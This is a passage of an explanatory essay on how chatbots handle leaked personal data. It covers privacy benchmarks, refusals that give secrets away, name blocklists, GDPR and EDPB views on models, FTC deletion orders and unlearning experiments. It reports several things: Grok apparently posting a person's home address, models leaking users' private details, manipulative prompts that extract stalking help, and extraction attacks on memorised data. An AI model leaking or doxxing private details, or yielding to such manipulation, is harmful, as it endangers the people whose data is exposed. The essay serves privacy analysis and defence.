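Most policies also make an exception for public officials and matters of public interest. This exception is justified, but it should depend on the information as much as on the person. Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, is famous and had posted a photograph of his vandalised front lawn. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that Grok then appeared to post his exact address on the social network X. Readers may have been curious about where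 he lives, but they didn't need to know. A minister's undeclared house might be a public matter because it bears on the minister's honesty, but even then readers need to know that it exists and who paid for it more than they need the house number.

A workable policy probably combines these ideas. For a few kinds of information, such as passwords, identity numbers and private people's home addresses, disclosure to an anonymous stranger is almost always wrong, so a rule of always refusing gives nearly the same results as careful judgement and is much harder to manipulate. For everything else, the chatbot has to consider the context.

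### How well models judge context

The available tests suggest that models do not yet protect private information reliably. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao and colleagues gave models private material and an ordinary task, such as writing a message. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing a detail was acceptable than when carrying out the task. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%.

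*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tested newer models on invented users, each with more than 100 personal details in the chatbot's memory. A detail such as a medical diagnosis might be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. Models with lower rates often achieved them by also withholding details the task needed.

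GPT-5 had violations for only 0.1% of details after a single task, but the share rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The model leaked different details on different runs of the same prompt. A person who wants a secret can ask again, so the figure for a single answer is a poor measure of how well the secret is protected.

Both studies tested whether a model passes on its own user's details to other people. Requests for a stranger's secrets may be easier to handle, because the model can refuse outright without spoiling a task, but they may also be harder, because a memorised string has no label showing its source. The tests therefore support fixed refusals for the most dangerous details, but developers can't use them to estimate how often a particular chatbot would reveal a memorised password.

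### When a refusal gives the secret away

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a colleague was a member of a dating site for married people. If the chatbot answers "no" for people who weren't members and refuses to answer for people who were, a refusal reveals that the colleague was a member.

A partial pattern is enough to do harm. Let *m* be the chance, before asking, that the colleague was a member. Suppose that the chatbot always refuses for members and refuses for non-members with probability *r*. After a refusal:

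chance that the colleague was a member = *m* ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*)

If *m* is 5% and *r* is 10%, a refusal raises the chance of membership from 5% to about 34%. If *r* is 100%, the chance stays at 5%, so the questioner learns nothing. The chatbot must therefore decide whether to refuse based on the question alone. It should refuse to discuss whether anyone is a member of such a site, including people who appear in no leak.

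The Model Spec makes the same point with a harmless example. A model's confidential instructions tell it never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions contain that word. Answering "yes" would reveal the instruction and answering "no" would be a lie, so the Spec recommends a plain refusal that neither confirms nor denies that the word is there.

A false denial can cause harm, even though it may look kinder than a refusal. If the colleague asks the chatbot whether their own data has leaked, a false "no" could stop them from changing a password or warning their family. Users who find out that the chatbot lies about some leaks also have no reason to believe it about others.

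Some trick questions make even a refusal informative, and OpenAI's October 2025 Spec permits a lie as a last resort. The lie must be strictly necessary to protect something that higher-level instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or the user must clearly be acting in bad faith to extract those instructions. Extending this narrow exception from instructions to leaked personal data would be a mistake, because a chatbot that refuses every question of a given type has no need to lie.

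A refusal should be worded so that it is true whatever the model has memorised, such as "I don't give out private people's home addresses." "I don't have that information" may be false, and the model can't inspect its own parameters to check. The model should also avoid adding "for security reasons" only when it recognises a name from a leak, because the phrase would then reveal that the name was in the leak.

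### Who is asking, and whether the answer is real

Novak was entitled to his own phone number, but four chatbots refused to give it to him. Grok recognised that he was asking about himself and still refused. The refusal seems right, because even if Grok had matched him to an account in his name, the account could have belonged to an impostor, or someone else could have been holding his phone.

Anyone can make up excuses like his, such as an emergency or having once had the number. *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that manipulative prompts can lead chatbots to give answers that would help a stalker spy on a victim. A story that the chatbot can't check should therefore change its answer only if little harm would follow from the story being false. In a real emergency, the police or ambulance service can find an address,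 and the chatbot can tell the user how to contact them.

Chatbots also can't reliably tell whether a string from memory is real. Warning that a phone number may be wrong helps the user but doesn't protect the number's owner. ChatGPT told Novak that it couldn't verify whether his old number was still active, but anyone could still have called whoever has it now. OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Spec added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and guidance on questions that contain false assumptions. That guidance is useful here because a question like "which password did Maria use in the 2019 leak?" can lead the model to accept that there was a leak and then make up a password. The chatbot should refuse to guess, because many people choose similar passwords and an invented one could be right.

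### Blocking names

The bluntest remedy is to stop a chatbot from writing a particular name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon fixed the problem. Several other names still triggered the error, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

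A block of this kind works at once and doesn't require retraining, so it protected Hood in a way that a promise to improve accuracy could not. But many people share a name, and a block on one David Mayer stops the chatbot from discussing any of them. It also prevents ordinary work, such as summarising a contract that one of them signed. Anyone who wants to keep ChatGPT from reading a web page could put a blocked name on it. The error also reveals that something is unusual about the person, which leads people to speculate about what it is.

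The list of blocked names is also sensitive. If it leaked, it would help anyone looking for victims find people who had asked a chatbot company for protection. The Model Spec makes a similar point about detailed rules against revealing dangerous information, which can themselves contain that information.

Blocking works much better for access keys than for passwords. A long random key belongs to a single account and has no innocent use in a conversation, so a filter can block it without affecting anyone else. The filter can compare hashes, so the company doesn't need a readable list of keys. Blocking doesn't work for a password such as "maria1987", because many people might use it and it could appear in harmless text.

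### Five requests

If a user types a woman's full name and the word "address", the chatbot should decline in the same words whether or not it could find her, and it should not offer her employer or relatives instead. It can suggest ways to contact her that let her decide whether to reply, such as a message through a mutual friend or a professional networking site. A user who needs to deliver court papers can hire a process server, whose work is subject to legal rules. If the user has the woman's business card and asks whether the office is near a station, the chatbot can answer, because the user already has the address and she gave it out so that people could find her office.

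Another user gives an email address, says it is his own, and asks which of his passwords leaked. The chatbot should never supply the password. The real owner can reset it, so he gains almost nothing from seeing it, but an impostor could use it to get into the account and perhaps several others with the same password. The chatbot can send the user to Have I Been Pwned, whose password check never receives the full password, and tell him to change the leaked password everywhere he used it. If he has already pasted the password into the chat, the chatbot should advise him to treat it as exposed, and should not pass it to an outside service to check whether it leaked.

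If a programmer pastes in code that contains a working access key and asks why it crashes, the chatbot should fix the bug, replace the key with an obvious placeholder in its reply, and recommend cancelling the old key and storing the new one outside the code. Refusing would protect nobody, because the programmer already has the key. The chatbot shouldn't test whether the key works, since that would mean logging in to somebody's account. If a user instead asks for a working key to a paid mapping service, the chatbot should give only a placeholder and explain how to apply for a key. A model might produce a key from its training data, and neither the chatbot nor the user could tell whether it was real without trying it.

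An AI agent that finds a key while working in a company's files needs a stricter rule because it can use the key. Under the Model Spec, an agent about to send sensitive data through a tool should consider how sensitive the data is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what side effects might follow and whether the user agreed. An agent that found a key to another company's database would lack that agreement unless someone had authorised it to log in.

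The request about a minister's leaked emails is the one most likely to deserve a full answer. Suppose newspapers have reported emails in which the minister promised a contract to a friend. The chatbot should describe what they reported, link to the articles, and mention any dispute about whether the emails are genuine. Refusing would protect the minister from legitimate scrutiny. But the chatbot should leave out the minister's medical appointments and the phone numbers of junior staff, which don't help anyone judge the contract. It also shouldn't quote the emails from memory, because the model may have learned from a partial or altered copy, and a convincing but invented quotation from a minister could do serious damage. That risk is lower if a reporter uploads the emails and asks for a timeline, because the chatbot can point to the passage behind each entry and the reporter can check it.

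Finally, a woman writes that her data was exposed in a breach and that a man has been following her. She asks for everything the chatbot can find out about her. She has the strongest claim of the five, but the man could send the same message in her name. The chatbot can't list what its model memorised about her in any case, and an attempt would mix real details with invented ones.

The model can still help her a great deal without revealing anything. It can explain how to find out which breaches contain her email address, how to ask people-search sites to remove her details, and how to check her phone and shared accounts for tracking. It should also direct her to a domestic abuse organisation or the police for help that needs a person, because a mistake could put her in danger.

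The company can give her a fuller answer outside the chat, once it has checked who she is. Have I Been Pwned already does something similar with breaches it treats as sensitive, including Ashley Madison's, showing them only to someone who has proved that they control the email address. A chatbot company could search its training data for her details on the same terms, and in Europe she can also ask it to erase them.

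## When the unlawful source is discovered after training

When someone asks a chatbot company to erase her details, the company may look closely at its training files for the first time. Suppose it finds them in a copy of a hacked forum's database, which its crawler saved two years ago. The company can delete the file in minutes, but it has already trained a model on the file, and people use that model every day.

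### Six remedies, from mildest to most severe

| Remedy | What it does for the person in the data | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Stops the chatbot from repeating known details, often within hours | The data stays in the model |
| Deleting the source files | Keeps her data out of future models, and out of any later leak from the company | The existing model doesn't change |
| Unlearning (changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data) | Makes the model less likely to produce her details | Some of the data may remain, and it is hard to prove otherwise |
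| Retraining without the data | Gives her a model that never saw this copy of her details | Old copies of the model may survive |
| Compensation | Pays for harm she has already suffered | Nothing changes in the model |
| Model deletion | Destroys whatever the company's model memorised, and the company's profit from it | Copies that other people downloaded |

A company can combine these. A filter is the obvious first step, but it is no use against someone who has downloaded the weights.

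The company should lock the source file away and record where it came from, rather than delete it straight away. It needs the file to work out whose data is in it, warn those people, build the filter and test what the model memorised. It should delete the file once this work is done.

How much retraining a developer has to do depends partly on record-keeping. A developer who saved copies of the model during training, and knows when the stolen file was first used, can restart from the last copy saved before then. If the file was first used four-fifths of the way through, the developer has to repeat only the last fifth of the training.

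Compensation ranks near the severe end of the six remedies because the total can be large, as in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A single victim of a data breach might receive very little, but compensation is the only one of the six that addresses past harm. None of them removes the original dump from the internet.

### Whether a model contains personal data

In Europe, the choice of remedy depends heavily on whether the law treats the model itself as containing personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, who enforces data protection law in one German state, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models never contain personal data. The commissioner offered the paper as a contribution to debate.

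The commissioner's main argument is that tokens and the relationships between them are not linked to any particular person. A model splits the name Mia Müller into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters record how likely each token is to follow others. A library card number, by contrast, is personal data because the library's records link it to one person.

The second argument rests on EU case law, which counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate time, money or labour. The commissioner thinks extraction attacks may fail both tests, since they take expertise, may break German law, and require the original training data to confirm that a result is real.

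It follows that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model. It also follows that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, another company may still use it lawfully.

The token argument seems weak. A database also stores a name as units that mean nothing separately, and what matters is whether somebody can get the information back out. If typing the start of a sentence reliably produces Maria's door code, it makes little difference to her that the model generated the code instead of looking it up. The argument about effort is better, but Makhlouf and colleagues got hundreds of real email addresses by prompting older models with blank email headers, and a stranger doesn't need the training data to call a phone number. Germany's federal regulator also disagrees, warning that models can reproduce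 personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, rejected a blanket answer five months after the Hamburg paper. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

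- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the available technology and what else an attacker may know. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't pass.

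The developer has to supply the evidence. Authorities look at how it chose its sources, what it filtered out, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. This standard is hard to meet for a model trained on a breach dump. In the earlier example of the support forum, finding nothing in a test of 1,000 messages would still leave up to 630 extractable messages among 210,000, too many to call the risk insignificant "for any data subject". A password model trained on a list without usernames is much more likely to meet the standard, because most of the passwords don't identify anyone.

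### The EDPB's three scenarios

The Irish authority had also asked what happens to a model after unlawful training, and the EDPB answered with three scenarios. To illustrate them with the support forum, suppose a developer trained a chatbot on members' stolen messages without a legal basis.

**If the developer runs the chatbot itself and the model still contains personal data,** the authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects the later use. Developers often rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. The unlawful training counts in that weighing, partly because the forum's members would not expect anyone to use their messages this way. If the authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can't keep processing it in the chatbot.

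**Another organisation adopts the model, which still contains personal data.** A clinic that installs the chatbot is responsible for its own processing and can't simply blame the developer. It must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB's examples of what to check are:

- the source of the training data
- whether the data came from a personal data breach
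- whether an authority or court has found that the training broke the law

The riskier the use, the more thorough the assessment should be. A clinic would have to check more carefully than a shop that uses a model to sort its own stock lists. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a declaration that the system complies with data protection law. Authorities may take the declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive. Filters that the clinic can't switch off may count in its favour.

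**The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the unlawful training doesn't make the later use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to anything users type into the chatbot.

The Hamburg view would in effect put every language model in the third scenario, without any test. Even with a test, a developer in that scenario can break the law, anonymise the result and keep much of the benefit, though authorities can still act against the original training.

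Data protection authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. They may weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether retraining could fix the problem, so erasing a model is closer to a last resort than a standard penalty. National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

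### What an erasure request can achieve

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask a controller to erase data about them that it processed unlawfully, subject to some conditions. On the EDPB's reasoning, a request could cover the model if the model still contains the person's data. The Hamburg view would limit the request to the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

The company can search its training files for the woman's name and email address, delete what it finds, keep her details out of the next model and test whether the current one reproduces them. Article 19 may also require it to tell other organisations that received the model. The EDPB lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the extra safeguards a company might adopt, but it is uncertain how well they work.

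An erasure request solves the problem only for the person who makes it. The forum's other members are in the same file, and most will never learn of it. Once the company knows that the file came from a hack, it has no good reason to wait for 210,000 separate requests. An authority can also order the company to erase the members' data even if none of them has requested it.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

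EU governments want to make AI training easier to justify, though they have changed their minds about how. The European Commission proposed a GDPR clause expressly allowing developers to train on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Member states opposed the clause in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their agreed position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored it.

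KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the proposed Article 88 bis would let developers process personal data without consent when they build or run a model, if they have a legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training has been legally disputed. The clause is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, says the change would create "massive loopholes".

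The clause would probably help developers who scrape public posts more than those who use stolen files. Legitimate interest normally requires that the interest be lawful, that the processing be necessary, and that people's rights not outweigh the interest. Using a breach dump would often fail the last condition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments also want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, so the argument over whether a model contains personal data would continue.

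### Model deletion in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms five years before the EDPB's opinion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, traces the remedy to this case. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected data about Facebook users and their friends through an app, and it did not contest the case. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required it to destroy the data, and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it even in part, within ten days of the order taking effect. The firm also had to name everyone it had shared the data with and swear that it had complied. It could keep material that a government agency had asked for, which is a sensible exception where the data is also evidence.

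The next important case involved a company with a product to lose. Everalbum ran an app for storing photographs. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. It had combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public datasets to develop facial recognition, which it also sold to businesses. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete:

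- the photographs and videos of users who had closed their accounts
- the face data it had derived from users who had not given express consent
- any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos

The final order, as quoted by the law firm Weil, covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, so it still applied to a model if public faces had been mixed into the training data. Applied literally to a web crawl, the same wording would cover a model trained on billions of pages even if only one was stolen.

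The FTC later used the remedy in several more settlements. Mintz (2024) describes a December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. The legal scholar Christina Lee distinguishes cases like this, where the harm came from how a company used its model, from those where the company built the model on unlawfully collected data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, she concludes that model deletion is often inappropriate. Training on stolen data falls into the second group, where the remedy was first used.

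The FTC now seems reluctant to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador calling the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", although he said no option had been ruled out. On the same day the FTC released a settlement that required no deletion or payment from the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photographs and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy.

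According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had destroyed 3 million OKCupid user photographs, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai had held the photographs for up to 12 years, and it did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

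Federal policy has moved the same way. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the government used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. That order concerned what customers might do with the tool, so setting it aside doesn't rule out ordering a developer to delete a model built on unlawfully obtained data. But a developer in 2026 has much less reason to expect such an order than one in 2021 had.

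Private lawsuits haven't filled the gap so far. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated files, but the approval order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes no duty to destroy a trained model, even an unreleased one trained on those files.

### How unlearning works and why data can come back

Unlearning would avoid the choice between keeping a tainted model and destroying it. One common approach reverses ordinary training for the unwanted text. The software minimises:

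loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to remove

The number λ sets how strongly the software alters the model to remove the secret. A small value may leave the secret in place, and a large one can damage the rest of the model.

If the model gives Maria's door code, 4417, a probability of 90%, its loss on the code is about 0.15 bits. Unlearning should raise that loss to about 13.3 bits, the loss of a model that had never seen the code, and no higher. If unlearning goes too far, 4417 becomes the least likely of all 10,000 codes. The model will never recite it, but an attacker who can see the probabilities could find it by looking for the lowest one.

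The ideal test of unlearning compares the changed model with one trained from scratch without the data. This requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid, so it is practical mainly for small models. Otherwise, a tester has to rerun the extraction tests, including with reworded prompts and in other languages, and check that the model still works.

Suppressed data can return because a change to the model may block one way of extracting the data without removing it. The model may stop completing "Maria's door code is" but still give the code when asked for it in French. Later training can also strengthen what remains, so a customer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could bring the code back by accident.

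Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, tested a different approach that edits one part of the model directly. They further trained OPT, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on customer support conversations mixed with the first 200 passwords from the RockYou list. Each password appeared in a line such as "My credential is '1234567890'". They repeated the training data 200 times to make the model memorise it. When they then prompted the model with "My credential is", they recovered 37 of the 200 passwords.

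To find where the model held the passwords, they compared its internal activity on real passwords and on altered versions, for example with a zero in place of the letter O. They then changed the parameters of one layer that responded strongly to the difference, at two strengths:

| Model | Passwords recovered | Next words predicted correctly in Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original OPT, before the passwords | Not tested | 40% |
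| After training on the passwords | 37 | Not reported |
| After a mild edit | 5 | 32% |
| After a stronger edit | 0 | 10% |

The zero is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the passwords, since a model that has lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text may be too broken to produce them. Further training on Wikipedia text raised the model's accuracy only to 19%, and a tester should look for the passwords again after that kind of repair.

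The accuracy figures are also rough because they come from a handful of samples. The 40% was measured before the password training, which may have caused some of the drop. But the fall from 32% to 10% is due to the stronger edit. The passwords were common ones, so the original model might have guessed a few.

Scale is another problem. The method that Marinelli and Eckhoff adapted normally changes one fact at a time, and they report that a model's performance suffers after only about 100 such edits, though a newer version handles more. A breach dump may contain millions of records. To remove them one by one, the company would have to keep a readable copy of each until it had finished.

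### Weighing the cost against the deterrent

The case for deleting models rests largely on deterrence. Let *S* be what a company saves by using unlawful data, *C* the cost of losing the model, and *q* the chance that somebody finds out and a regulator orders deletion. The expected loss outweighs the saving if *q* × *C* is greater than *S*. To use invented figures, if stolen data saves a company $2 million and replacing the model would cost $50 million, a 4% chance of losing the model cancels the saving. If the company would only have to delete the source files, *C* is close to zero and the threat of deletion does little to deter it.

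A fine could deter just as well as deletion, and a regulator can fit its size to the offence. European authorities can impose fines, but the FTC had no power to impose penalties for the violations it alleged against OkCupid. Deletion is therefore more valuable in the United States than the current commissioners' reluctance suggests.

But the cost of deletion depends on what the model cost to build, not on how many people it harmed. A small company that deliberately trains on a million medical messages might lose a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A large one that overlooked a single stolen page could lose far more, although it saved nothing by including the page. The threat of deletion might still make the large company more careful. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told CyberScoop that companies that don't track their data may have to delete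 more than those that do.

Deletion is easiest to justify where a developer chose the stolen data and can easily replace the model. Password models like the one in *PassGPT+* take little compute to train, so a team that had to remove a dump from one should retrain it from scratch instead of relying on an edit that might not work. Marinelli and Eckhoff used a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and stores everything newly learned in a small add-on. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on stolen forum messages this way, and kept the two parts separate, could delete the add-on and keep the original model.

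Deleting a large general model immediately would usually be out of proportion if it picked up one copy of the dump in a crawl. The company should filter the model's output, test it thoroughly, warn the forum and leave the file out of its next model. If the tests show that strangers can extract members' messages and a filter can't reliably stop them, the company should withdraw the model until it has retrained it. If it has already published the weights, it can withdraw its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded, so the members will remain at risk.
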